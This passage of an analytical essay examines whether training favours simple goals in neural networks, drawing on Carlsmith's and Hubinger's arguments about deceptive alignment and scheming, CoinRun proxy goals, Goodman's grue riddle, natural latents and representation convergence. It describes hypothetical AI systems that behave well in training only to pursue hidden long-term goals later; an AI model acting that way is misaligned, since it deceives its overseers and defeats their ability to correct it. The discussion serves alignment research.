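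Carlsmith illustrates pointers with two concepts, pleasure and wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Suppose pleasure takes 23 parameters to represent and wabi-sabi takes 10,000, and the network keeps its concepts in something like a database, ordered by size, with pleasure in 15th place and wabi-sabi in 125,355th. In binary, 15 has 4 digits and 125,355 has 17. Pointing to wabi-sabi therefore takes only 13 more bits than pointing to pleasure, even though representing it takes almost 10,000 more parameters.

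Even this small difference depends on the ordering. Carlsmith asks why it should take more to point at a complicated concept than at a simple one, since "go for that" is equally short in both cases. Anyone who thinks simple concepts are easier to point at has to explain why concepts that take few parameters to store should also be easy to look up.

Conditional complexity still depends on the computer U, and the invariance theorem still applies. A ranking of two goals is therefore guaranteed to hold in another language only if their complexities differ by more than twice the translation constant. If no pointer to a goal is longer than 50 bits, the difference cannot exceed 50 bits, so the guarantee requires a constant below 25 bits, which is very short for an interpreter. A rich world model might describe the other language, so that a pointer to that description could replace the interpreter,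 but this pointer could also be longer than 25 bits. Taking the world model as given shortens the description of every goal, but it also makes the choice of language matter more when we compare two goals.

### World model, optimiser and goal

Hubinger relies on a similar idea in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), a talk about whether training might produce systems that behave well only as a means to some other end. He pictures a network as having three parts: a world model, a procedure for finding ways to achieve a goal, and the goal itself. The complexity of the network is then roughly

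C(network) = C(world model) + C(optimisation procedure) + C(goal).

He assumes that the training is so demanding that any network that does well must understand both the world and what its designers want. The first two terms are then about the same for every candidate and cancel when we compare a network that has the proxy goal with one that has the intended goal:

C(proxy network) − C(intended network) = C(proxy goal) − C(intended goal).

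Hubinger offers this as a concrete picture that may lead to more general conclusions, without claiming that real networks will look like it.

On this view, a network can have the intended goal either by containing a full specification of what the designers want or by containing a pointer to the place in its world model that represents what they want. The specification takes more bits the more complicated their wishes are. Hubinger compares a network with a pointer to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees after hatching. The duckling needs no built-in description of its mother, only a rule for finding her. But if it sees a human first, it follows the human.

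A pointer can therefore be simple and still pick out a proxy. Hubinger lists some pointers that a system might learn instead of the right one, such as whatever a certain computer encodes, whatever the person in a certain chair says, or whatever Bob, the head of the company, says. If Bob sits in that chair throughout training, the last two pointers lead to the same behaviour, but they pick out different people when someone else sits there. Hubinger thinks this is why getting the pointer exactly right takes a lot of further training.

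Carlsmith questions whether the three parts separate so neatly. A network's pursuit of a goal may be spread messily through its parameters, and different goals may need different reasoning to turn them into actions. That reasoning could take extra parameters, so some of the difference in complexity between two goals would lie in the optimisation procedure.

The subtraction is also sensitive to small errors. Suppose the world model and the optimisation procedure together take up a trillion parameters, and this total differs by one part in a billion between the network with the proxy goal and the one with the intended goal. That is a thousand parameters, far more than the few dozen that the pointers take up. The comparison would depend on the goals alone only if everything else cancelled almost perfectly.

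*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) applies the same reasoning to language models that have learned only to predict text. Hubinger and colleagues argue that "satisfy human preferences" remains a complicated goal even for a network with a perfect world model, because the network still has to single out which facts about people count as their preferences. Predicting the next word seems much simpler, since nearly all the difficulty lies in modelling the world that the text describes. Carlsmith says he is confused about why predicting the next word should be a significantly simpler goal than getting reward.

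The prediction goal is also ambiguous, because a model that predicts text has to predict it from some source, which Hubinger and colleagues call the model's "camera". The camera could be whatever appears on certain websites between 2015 and 2022, or it could be whichever stream of data, anywhere in the world, most probably produced the model's input. The two agree on ordinary training text but could lead to different predictions in unusual situations, and the network must contain enough information to pick one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting data in as straightforward a way as possible, so that the intended camera has a short description. The first camera's description includes dates, as the definition of grue does, and whether it is the simpler of the two again depends on what the network can already refer to with little extra information.

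### Carlsmith's estimates

Carlsmith tries to limit how much any of this could matter by estimating the number of parameters involved. Language models such as GPT-4, which he takes to have about a trillion parameters, seem able to represent ideas like honesty and helpfulness. Suppose that such a model devotes at most 1% of its parameters to concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 of them. Then

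(1% × 1,000,000,000,000) / 10,000 = 1,000,000,

so honesty takes about a million parameters, or one millionth of the model. Carlsmith considers this estimate conservative, and notes that a large English dictionary has about 500,000 words. With that many concepts, each would take only 20,000 parameters. If a rival goal took a single parameter to represent, a network that pursued it instead of honesty would save at most 999,999.

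The saving is smaller still if the network represents honesty whatever its goal is, because then only the pointers differ. Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, that could become goals. There are 2^50 strings of 50 bits, so each concept can have its own string as an address, and an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average. If one bit takes one parameter and the goal has a roughly average address, pointing at it instead of at the concept with the shortest address takes at most 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

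Whether 50 parameters are negligible depends on why training favours simple goals. Carlsmith's preferred reason is that a simpler goal frees parameters for other uses that raise the reward, and 50 spare parameters in a trillion can raise it only slightly. But suppose each extra bit halves the probability that training produces a goal, just as each extra bit in a program halves the probability of producing it by coin tosses. A goal that is 50 bits simpler would then be about a million billion times as likely.

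In his talk, Hubinger also measures the problem in bits. He imagines that training favours the wrong kind of model by some number of bits, which designers must offset. He thinks ten bits, a factor of about a thousand, would be manageable, while 10,000 bits might mean rethinking how people train networks. He thinks it is unclear which is closer to the truth. So people can draw opposite conclusions from the same small number of bits, because they disagree about how strongly training responds to each bit.

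### From the average goal to a particular pair

Both estimates are averages. If 10,000 concepts together take up 10 billion parameters, the average is one million per concept, but the concept of honesty could take up 100 million.

The average length of a pointer puts even looser limits on the length of any one pointer. Suppose a list has 2^50 concepts, and all but one have their own 50-bit address. The remaining concept gets the last unused 50-bit string followed by 999,950 more bits, so its address is a million bits long. This adds less than a billionth of a bit to the average. The code is still almost perfectly efficient, but one goal has an extremely long address, and the average doesn't show which goal that is. Carlsmith's figure of 50 parameters therefore depends on his assumption that the goal has a roughly average address. He expects the details of the argument to be tricky and does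 not work them out.

If a network could also use the plain list of 50-bit strings, one extra bit could signal which of the two codes came next, and no address would need to be longer than 51 bits. This seems to rule out the million-bit case for any network flexible enough to use both codes. Gaps of up to about 50 bits are still possible, however, and the direction of the gap is still open.

A codebook, a list that pairs each concept with an address, shows why. Here are two codebooks for four concepts from CoinRun:

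| Concept | First codebook | Second codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0 | 110 |
| End wall | 10 | 10 |
| Right-hand direction | 110 | 0 |
| Lava | 111 | 111 |

In both sets of addresses, no address begins with another, so a reader always knows where one ends. Both sets have an average length of 2.25 bits, with addresses ranging from one to three bits. The coin's address is two bits shorter than the right-hand direction's in the first set and two bits longer in the second. Any property that depends only on the list of lengths is the same for both sets, so it can't determine whether the intended goal or the proxy is simpler.

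The list also has to include the right entries. Suppose a codebook has addresses for the croin and the crall, the two contrived targets that trade places outside training-type levels, but none for the coin or the end wall. Specifying the coin would then take three addresses, for the croin, the crall and training-type levels, and an instruction to combine them.

This is Goodman's riddle again, except that a network's codebook, if it has one, is part of the network rather than a notation we choose. To find out which goal is simpler for that network, we would have to know what determines its codebook.

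### Frequency and salience in training

One possibility is that the length of a concept's address depends on how often the network uses the concept, since an efficient code gives the shortest addresses to the most common items. A concept that the network uses a quarter of the time would get a 2-bit address, and one that it uses once in a million times would get an address of about 20 bits.

Frequency could explain why a network trained on CoinRun would be able to refer to coins more simply than to umbrellas. It does much less to distinguish the coin from the end wall, because every training level contains both. It cannot distinguish the coin from the croin, because every use of the first concept during training is also a use of the second. We have to decide which concept a network was using before we can count how often it used it, and the same difficulty affects Goodman's appeal to entrenchment.

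Carlsmith considers a broader version, in which whatever was salient during training becomes simpler to pursue. He notes that salience would also favour the intended goal, since the designers' target is usually prominent in training. This counts against any argument that uses salience only to explain why a model learns a proxy instead.

### Concepts inherited from pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, before anyone rewards the model for particular behaviour. It gives the model concepts from human writing. People write about coins and honesty but never about croins, so pretraining probably makes familiar concepts much easier for the model to use than contrived ones.

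For one way of training, there is a formula for what the model inherits. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model's outputs move away from those of the pretrained model. If P₀(x) is the probability that the pretrained model gives to a text *x*, r(x) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is a model with

P(x) ∝ P₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β).

*Conditioning Predictive Models* credits Korbak and colleagues with showing that this is approximately Bayesian updating, with the pretrained model as the prior. When two texts earn the same reward, the exponential factor cancels, so their odds remain as they were after pretraining. If the first text was ten times as probable as the second, it still is. In the same way, observing green emeralds left the odds between the green and grue hypotheses unchanged.

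The formula applies to texts, so applying it to goals requires a further assumption, which Hubinger and colleagues call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of rewarding language models for responses that people like. The hypothesis is that the rewarded model still predicts text, and that the reward has only selected what kind of text it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues consider this plausible but uncertain. They point out that even if it is true, a reward for helpfulness could select text by a very helpful AI or text by an AI pretending to be helpful. Both fit the reward, and the pretrained model would determine their relative weight.

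An experiment in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) gives some direct evidence that pretraining affects generalisation. Each task had an aligned and a misaligned version, and the researchers set the misaligned fraction in pretraining at four levels between 32.5% and 100%. After 15,000 steps of pretraining, they trained the models on the aligned version for 3,000 steps. They then fine-tuned the models for eight steps on misaligned examples of one task in one subject area, and measured how far the misaligned behaviour spread to other areas.

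For an easy task, the pretraining mix made little difference, and the misaligned behaviour spread to other areas 15–18% of the time at every level. For a hard task, the ratio of the spread to the change in the original area rose from about 0.20 to about 0.37 as the misaligned fraction increased. The researchers suggest that when a task is hard to learn, models rely on pretraining to build the representations that carry over from one area to another. The comparison covers only one easy task and one hard one, but the same eight steps of fine-tuning led to broader or narrower generalisation depending on what the model had learned before.

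Even if a model inherits human concepts, it could learn either the intended goal or a proxy when both are familiar to it. It also may not rank goals by simplicity as we do, as the experts' surprise at emergent misalignment suggests.

### Ease of repurposing

Carlsmith thinks that gradient descent may be able to reuse many of the parameters that represent a concept when it turns the concept into a goal. The goal would then add only the complexity needed for this reuse, which may have little to do with how complicated the concept is. He admits that this makes the added complexity even harder to estimate, because our sense that honesty is more complicated than pleasure no longer helps.

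The complexity of a goal given what the model already represents could be measured, though. Researchers could train copies of one pretrained network on situations where only one of two goals earns reward, then compare how much each copy had to change, or how many examples it needed, before it reliably pursued its goal. Turner and Soligo's efficiency measure for narrow and general misbehaviour came close to this. Researchers could use such measurements to predict which goal the network would learn from data that fit both, and training it on that data could show the prediction to be wrong.

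The result would apply to the network as it was when measured, since a concept has to exist before training can repurpose it. Hubinger describes a network that learns crude goals early, such as moving right, and only later has a good enough concept of a coin for training to replace the crude goal with a pointer to that concept. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, the replacement earns almost no extra reward. The CoinRun networks started from random parameters and learned their concepts and goals together, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how simple the coin goal would have been for a network that already had the concept. Language models are closer to the case that conditional complexity describes, because they learn most of what they know about the world in pretraining.

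### Maximizing hydrogen

Hubinger distinguishes two views of how much this order matters. Under high path dependence, the order in which a network learns things affects which goal it ends up with, while under low path dependence, similar training processes converge on much the same solution. He considers both possible but leans slightly towards low path dependence. The evidence he cites is mixed. Training gives results similar to those of random sampling, which suggests low path dependence, but copies of one language model fine-tuned on the same data have generalised very differently.

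A thought experiment in *Scheming AIs* (2023) challenges theories that ignore the path training takes. Carlsmith considers systems that behave well in training to pursue some long-term goal later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this behavior, so reward does not restrict which goal a system learns, and only simplicity is left to do so. Suppose that training selects very strongly for simple goals, that the path does not matter, and that "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a network with a detailed world model. We should then expect the network to learn that goal, even if its training involved only gold coins and never hydrogen.

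Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction, though he grants that this may come from a more general doubt about ignoring the path training takes. Stories about proxy goals normally involve something connected with training, such as gold objects or the right-hand side of the screen. The maze and CoinRun agents ended up with goals of this kind, but this doesn't refute the hydrogen theory, because a CoinRun agent that cared only about hydrogen, and had no further plan, would have earned no reward.

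Someone could defend the theory by saying that concepts from training are simpler for the network to pursue. But simplicity would then depend on training history, because that history would help determine the codebook. The example also depends on a codebook. Hydrogen looks simple in a vocabulary based on physics, where it is the element with one proton. Carlsmith suggests that "threat" is probably the simpler concept for humans, because threats mattered more in the environment where humans evolved.

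### Fitness and priors

A framework called the behavioural selection model treats the origin of goals as a kind of natural selection. Each pattern of thinking in a network leads to certain actions in training, and these affect whether training strengthens the pattern or weakens it. A pattern is fit to the extent that its own actions cause it to survive into the finished system. If several patterns lead to equally fit behaviour, selection cannot choose among them, and the outcome depends on priors, meaning whatever else makes one pattern more likely than another. A rough way to combine the two is

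odds after training = prior odds × relative fitness.

Fitness can settle some cases without appeal to simplicity. If a faulty sensor sometimes rewards the parcel robot for leaving a parcel in a yellow canteen, the yellow-floor goal gets more reward than the intended goal, so training favours it even if the intended goal is simpler. If the sensor works and every yellow floor in training belongs to a loading bay, the two goals are equally fit, and which one training favours depends entirely on the prior.

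Simplicity is one such prior. The argument for it in this framework is that training reinforces a single goal in every situation where the goal applies, but reinforces each rule in a patchwork of special-purpose rules only occasionally. This may well favour one general goal over a patchwork, but it does not favour the loading-bay goal over the yellow-floor goal, because both apply in every warehouse. The framework also leaves out changes that come from a system reflecting on its own aims, which might matter more than selection does.

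People disagree about which goals are simple. Those who expect trained systems to seek reward often argue that reward is a simple goal that applies everywhere. Hubinger thinks reward-seeking is unlikely, partly because reward is usually complicated to specify in terms of the system's surroundings. "Reward" could mean the output of a mathematical function or the state of particular transistors. He expects the simplest targets to be things the system's world model represents directly, such as people. Neither side has measured what a network would need to add in order to pursue reward.

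Hubinger says researchers do not understand the inductive biases of machine learning well. He analyses only simplicity and speed (how much computation a network needs to reach an answer) because he thinks these are understood well enough to analyse, though he says there are certainly others. He gives the example of a network that he says always learns to sort objects by colour and not by shape, but the later maze experiments did not consistently reproduce this preference.

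## Whether some concepts are privileged by the world

A network's codebook, if it has one, comes from its training history, so a network with another history could have another codebook. But some philosophers think that "green" and "coin" fit the world in a way that "grue" and "croin" do not, and that a fair measure of simplicity should use only words that fit. The relabelling argument would then fail, because it allows every relabelling. Aaronson's suspicion that grue goes "against the grain of the world" is one such view.

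We can test each proposal on two pairs of goals from CoinRun. The first is the coin and the contrived croin, and the second is the coin and the end wall, which is as familiar as the coin.

### Past use and evolved similarity

Goodman's answer, entrenchment, relies on the record of which words people have successfully projected. In a community that had long projected "grue", that word would be entrenched instead of "green", and nothing in the theory makes that community's record worse than ours. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, adds that the record is hard to read, because someone has to decide when two hypotheses count as the same, and whether a kitchen experiment repeated a thousand times counts for more than one CERN experiment that took twenty years to prepare. Even a clear record can favour the wrong theory, because an old theory with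 many ad hoc corrections is better entrenched than a new one that is simple and accurate.

Counting how often people have projected the words "coin" and "end wall" might break the tie that entrenchment leaves between them. But the count would measure how people use words, and the CoinRun networks had never used language.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) recounts Quine's 1969 attempt to explain why some words become entrenched. Quine argued that evolution shaped human senses to notice some resemblances and not others, because noticing them helped our ancestors survive. Green things look alike to us because it was useful to recognise them. This gives us some reason to trust our sense of natural kinds (groupings that exist in nature and not only in our classifications), though later evidence can overturn that reason. Quine regarded this sense as a starting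 point and expected a mature science to replace it with the predicates of its best-confirmed theories.

This last step is a problem for anyone who wants to use natural kinds to choose between theories. Scorzato doubts that anyone can explain why "quark" is more natural than many grue-like concepts without pointing out that it appears in our best physics. In that case, our reason for calling "quark" natural depends on the physics, so its naturalness cannot also be a reason to accept the physics.

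He also objects that one can build an implausible theory entirely from natural kinds, by adding a long list of exceptions to a crude general law. The same is true of goals. "Reach the coin, or the end wall if there is a monster on the screen" uses only familiar kinds and fits every CoinRun training level. A list of approved kinds does not exclude this goal unless there is also a penalty for adding conditions.

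### Lewis's natural properties

The American philosopher David Lewis held that some properties are privileged by the world, not by the history of speakers. In 1983 he argued that a small minority of properties, which he called perfectly natural, account for how things really resemble one another and what they can do. He expected physics to identify them, and mass and electric charge are the usual examples. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones. The definition of "green" is long, but the definition of "grue" is longer because it includes the definitions of both "green" and "blue" and a clause about time. Green is therefore the more natural property, whatever language people speak.

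Lewis used this idea to protect his account of the laws of nature, which he took to be the axioms of the true theory that best combines simplicity with informative content. Without a restriction on vocabulary, anyone could invent a predicate F that applies to a thing just when it is in a world where a given theory holds. Any theory could then be stated as "everything is F", so all theories would be equally simple. Lewis therefore required the axioms to use only words for perfectly natural properties.

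Lewis's scale ranks the coin above the croin. It probably also ranks one of the coin and the end wall above the other, since two very long definitions are unlikely to have exactly the same length. So a follower of Lewis can maintain that one of these two goals really is simpler.

Titelbaum argues that evidence cannot reveal the special properties to someone who does not already favour some of them, and this argument applies to perfectly natural properties too. Even with a complete list of those properties, nobody could write out the definitions of other concepts in terms of them. The coin in a video game, for example, is a pattern of charges in a computer's memory, so its definition would have to describe the electronics. The networks received the pixels on the screen, and I see no reason to expect them to prefer short descriptions in terms of charge.

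### Convex regions

In 1990, the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors pictured concepts as regions in a conceptual space, whose axes are dimensions along which things can resemble one another, such as hue or temperature. He proposed that natural properties correspond to convex regions. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

Suppose we plot stones by the wavelength of light they reflect and the time they are first examined. Green is a band of wavelengths at all times, so its region is convex. A stone that reflects light of 520 nanometres, which is green, and is first examined two days before *t* is grue. So is a stone that reflects 470 nanometres, which is blue, and is first examined ten days after *t*. A quarter of the way along the line from the first to the second is a stone that reflects 507.5 nanometres and is first examined one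 day after *t*. This stone is green but first examined after *t*, so it is bleen, and the grue region is therefore not convex.

But a speaker of the grue language could draw the space with a "gruler" axis in place of wavelength. Grue would be the unbroken band, and green would be the region that breaks at *t*. Convexity therefore favours green only after someone has justified the axes. Gärdenfors takes his axes from perception, which gives a reason to prefer wavelength for human beings. For concepts that nobody can perceive or measure, such as the wave function of a quark, Scorzato thinks the choice of axes and distances is too arbitrary for the convexity test to be useful.

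If one axis of the space represents a level's background, the coin and the end wall both pass the test, but the croin fails because it switches from the coin to the end wall at the point where the backgrounds change.

### Charging for definitions

Scorzato keeps convexity but applies it only to measurements. He starts from a trick that resembles Lewis's predicate F. Any set of equations can be rearranged so that everything is on the left and zero is on the right. If we call everything on the left Ξ, the whole theory becomes

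Ξ = 0.

A theory made up of statements can be treated the same way, by defining a quantity that equals zero when the statements are true. Every theory, however absurd, can then be written as a single short assumption. The universal machine that printed the proxy goal after reading one bit likewise hid that goal's long description behind a short name.

Scorzato's solution is to make the theory account for how people measure Ξ. The theory must list a basic set of quantities that it assumes people can measure directly, along with the precision of each measurement. He also requires the result of a single direct measurement to be a central value with a convex range of error around it. For example, a thermometer reading can be 20 ± 1 degrees, but no single reading can be "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1".

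Suppose someone examines a new emerald at almost exactly *t*. The colour meter shows 520 ± 10 nanometres. The clock shows ten seconds before *t*, but it could be wrong by a minute. In terms of wavelength and time, the possible values form one connected box. In terms of grue and bleen, they split into two separate regions, because the emerald is grue if the true time is before *t* and bleen if it is after. By Scorzato's rule, the person has measured colour and time and then converted the results, rather than measuring grue directly.

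A supporter of grue could report one large box covering both possibilities, but it would include cases the instruments had excluded. A smaller box would overstate the instruments' precision. A supporter could also insist that some device detects grue directly, as Tamara's sensor appears to. Scorzato replies that matching the precision of ordinary instruments with such a device would require new physical laws and at least one new observable quantity. This quantity could not replace the existing ones, because some objects stay green past *t* and the theory must describe them too. So the grue theory either loses accuracy or needs more symbols.

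He then defines the epistemic complexity of a theory M as

C(M) = the length of the shortest set of assumptions in any formulation equivalent to M,

where equivalent formulations must match M both logically and in what people can measure, with the same precision. "Ξ = 0" generally drops out because it fails the second condition. Scorzato presents the result as independent of language, since what people can measure is not a matter of convention.

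The account also applies to cases without exotic physics. A satirical conspiracy theory claims that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. It has to assume that people rarely lie, except those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, who always lie. One could hide this exception by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except the supposed Bielefelders and assuming only that Ξ-people rarely lie. But every other finding about people would then have to be restated in terms of Ξ-people. The surveys behind those findings did not record who had lived in Bielefeld, so the shorter theory lacks the measurements it needs.

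A croin speaker is in the same position. The agent directly measures pixel values, and to locate the croin from them it has to identify the background, the coin and the wall. On this account, the croin is therefore less simple than the coin, and whether the coin is simpler than the wall depends on which has the shorter definition in terms of pixels. Nobody has made that comparison, and the result would depend on the agent's sensors, since a different camera would supply different measurements.

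There are two reasons for caution about Scorzato's account. The evidence for it consists of cases where it agrees with scientists' settled choices, and the published examples he cites are from his own papers. He also claims only that preferring simpler theories describes what scientists do, not that simpler theories are more likely to be true, so his account isn't a prediction about gradient descent.

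Scorzato thinks AI makes such criteria more urgent, because it blurs the line between scientists and everyone else and because neural networks differ radically from traditional scientific models. In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024), he argues that the networks have high epistemic complexity. If no one can review all of a model's assumptions, it is hard even to say what one is relying on. His argument concerns networks as scientific models and does not rank the goals a network might acquire.

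### A planet where diamonds are grue

What people can measure depends on their surroundings. In one thought experiment, a planet has several small green suns that are always in the sky and a large blue sun that rises and sets. Emeralds always look green and sapphires always look blue. Diamonds look green when only the green suns are up, and blue when the blue sun is up too.

The inhabitants have a use for a version of "grue" that means green while the blue sun is down and blue while it is up. We would call most grue things white. The inhabitants can tell that a stone is grue without seeing its colour or knowing the time, for instance by testing whether it is as hard as diamond. They have no use for "bleen", but on another planet, with one large green sun and several small blue ones, "bleen" would be useful and "grue" contrived.

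On Earth, as Swinburne's test assumes, we can learn an object's colour just by looking, and we hardly ever learn whether something is grue now without learning both its colour and the time. This explains why green is natural here, but the explanation depends on facts about Earth rather than on the form of the definition. A concept can also be useful even if its definition looks odd. Energy is a sum of separate terms for an object's height, speed, temperature and composition, which looks arbitrary, but physicists gave the sum one name because it is so useful in our universe.

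If naturalness depends on the surroundings, changing the surroundings can change what is natural. A person or a powerful AI could lock objects in boxes, smash the clocks, and fit each box with a lamp that lights up whenever the object inside is currently bleen. People could then easily tell whether an object is bleen but would struggle to tell whether it is blue.

Designers of training environments do something similar on a small scale. In the CoinRun training levels, the coin and the end wall always appear together, so an agent has no occasion to tell them apart, just as the inhabitants of the planet have no occasion to tell a diamond's green from its blue. Concepts that are natural in our world may not be natural in the agent's training environment.

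### Natural latents

If many different learners in the same world end up with the same concepts, that would be evidence that those concepts are privileged by the world. AI safety researchers often call this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly worked out the possible meanings before they hear the word. The paper proves a theorem about when two learners' concepts must be translatable.

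Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains how the observations are related by means of a latent, a variable Λ that neither of them observes directly. The theorem uses three conditions:

- **Agreement on observables.** The two models give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** Once the latent is known, one observation gives no further information about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
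- **Redundancy.** Either observation is enough by itself to determine the latent: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A latent that satisfies mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is an approximate example. Thermometers in two distant parts of the container give nearly the same reading, and once we know the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one part reveal almost nothing about those in the other.

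Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the observables and both their latents satisfy mediation. Then Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

The "if" part holds because Bob's latent accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. Redundancy means that Alice's latent can be determined from either observation, so it is part of what they have in common and Bob's latent must determine it. For the "only if" part, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ as well, and is therefore redundant.

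The result also holds approximately. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, then another thousand times, and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each batch. The two majorities usually agree. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second batch leaves, on average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority.

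The theorem can sometimes separate green from grue. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two photographs of one stone, and nothing in them shows the date. Either photograph shows the stone's colour, and the colour accounts for what they have in common. Neither shows whether the stone is grue, so green is part of a natural latent here and grue is not.

Now suppose that both photographs carry the date of the stone's first examination. The natural latent must then include both colour and date. But the pair "grue or bleen, and the date" contains the same information, so it satisfies the same conditions. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any two natural latents for the same observations determine each other. This makes it possible to translate between such vocabularies, but it doesn't pick out one of them.

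The positions of the coin and the end wall both satisfy redundancy. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two images of the same CoinRun level, taken a moment apart, and both show its right-hand end. Each image shows where both the coin and the wall are. By a corollary of the theorem, any variable that satisfies redundancy is a function of the natural latent, if there is one. The natural latent would therefore contain both positions, with neither ranked above the other. In the training levels, each position also determines the other.

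The theorem also requires that the two learners already agree in their predictions. A natural latent does not always exist, and the interesting ones are usually approximate. Wentworth and Lorell expect that learners with limited capacity will represent natural latents, because a natural latent contains only what is needed to explain how the observations are related. They offer this as an intuition, not a proven result.

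### Whether networks converge

The best-known claim that neural networks converge is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, networks' internal representations approach a common statistical model of reality as the networks improve, even when some learn from images and others from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the evidence as coming from measurements of whether different networks place similar items close together.

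One such measure uses a set of captioned photographs. For each photograph, researchers find the ten others that a vision network represents most similarly. They do the same for its caption in a language model, then count how many items appear in both groups of ten. Other measures compare all the similarities among the items at once, and the most common of these is centred kernel alignment (CKA).

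*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that large networks can score higher on such measures by chance. CKA gives unrelated networks a positive score, which grows with the number of values in each layer. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match. Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the pairing of images and captions and recalculating the scores, then corrected the original scores for 204 pairs of networks, using 1,024 captioned images.

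The table gives the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (all similarities at once) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (overall shape) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the measures behind these two findings differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret.

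Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that the trend in CKA can disappear because of how the correction treats the best match among many layers. For one family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, using the original study's data preparation, the corrected trend kept its direction. They consider it an open question whether overall structure converges.

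They also examined a finding that the overlap among ten nearest neighbours collapses when researchers test on many more items. This is partly because the ten nearest items in a larger set are closer, so the test depends on finer distinctions. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set, the overlap stayed nearly stable in most of their tests.

Agreement about neighbours is relevant to Goodman's problem because, as Quine observed, how similar two things are depends on which classes one treats as basic. Networks that agree about neighbours seem to treat roughly the same classes as basic, at least for ordinary photographs and captions. It is less clear whether they do so because of the world. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier research attributes convergence to shared training data, scale and training objectives. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026)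 describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but says researchers disagree about what the representations converge to.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state in someone's brain occurs whenever they see a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. The state's causes don't settle whether it represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or represents "dog, or horse in poor light" and is always right. Measures of alignment compare patterns of activity, so they cannot settle it either. Two networks could agree perfectly on the training levels of CoinRun while one represents the coin and the other the croin.

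Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the rest of the system does with a state, and whether using it leads to success or failure. This is closer to the question of goals, but most of the evidence on convergence comes from networks that represent images or text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as largely unexplored for networks that predict the effects of actions.

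### Useful features that people do not see

Networks may also converge on concepts that people do not share. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a network misclassifies it. In a well-known case that Buckner describes, researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people cannot see the difference, but the network labelled the new image a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers found that an image designed to fool one network often fools others, and that the others give it the same wrong label. They had first expected such errors to be quirks of individual networks.

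Buckner reports an explanation that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019. Networks they trained only on adversarial images could classify ordinary photographs. When they stripped the training images of features that people do not recognise, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. The features that caused the errors, which they call non-robust features, were therefore also useful for prediction in new photographs.

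So a predicate can be projectible, in Goodman's sense, even though no human language has a word for it. Quine's argument gives people a reason to trust their own sense of similarity, but it does not show that other ways of grouping things fail. Buckner suggests that networks may have started from a different sense of similarity.

Buckner thinks some non-robust features may be artefacts, which he distinguishes from both signal and noise, so he does not conclude that non-robust features are privileged by the world. A lens flare in a photograph reliably indicates a bright light, but its shape comes partly from the lens. Flickering sunlight in a German forest used to give Buckner a visual migraine, so the migraine predicted the forest perfectly without being a feature of it. But many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that people miss, and those contrasts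 help explain how the birds choose mates.

To tell artefacts from real features, Buckner recommends checking whether the same feature appears in networks with quite different designs, and whether changing the feature changes anything else in the world.

People and networks partly agree on how to classify images. Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which labels computers would give to adversarial images, many of them apparently meaningless, and people did better than chance on most of the images. Even so, a robot trained in warehouses with yellow bays might rely on some fine texture in the camera image that its designers never noticed. This proxy would be simple for the robot to represent, though contrived to describe in our vocabulary.

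### Rivals that are equally natural

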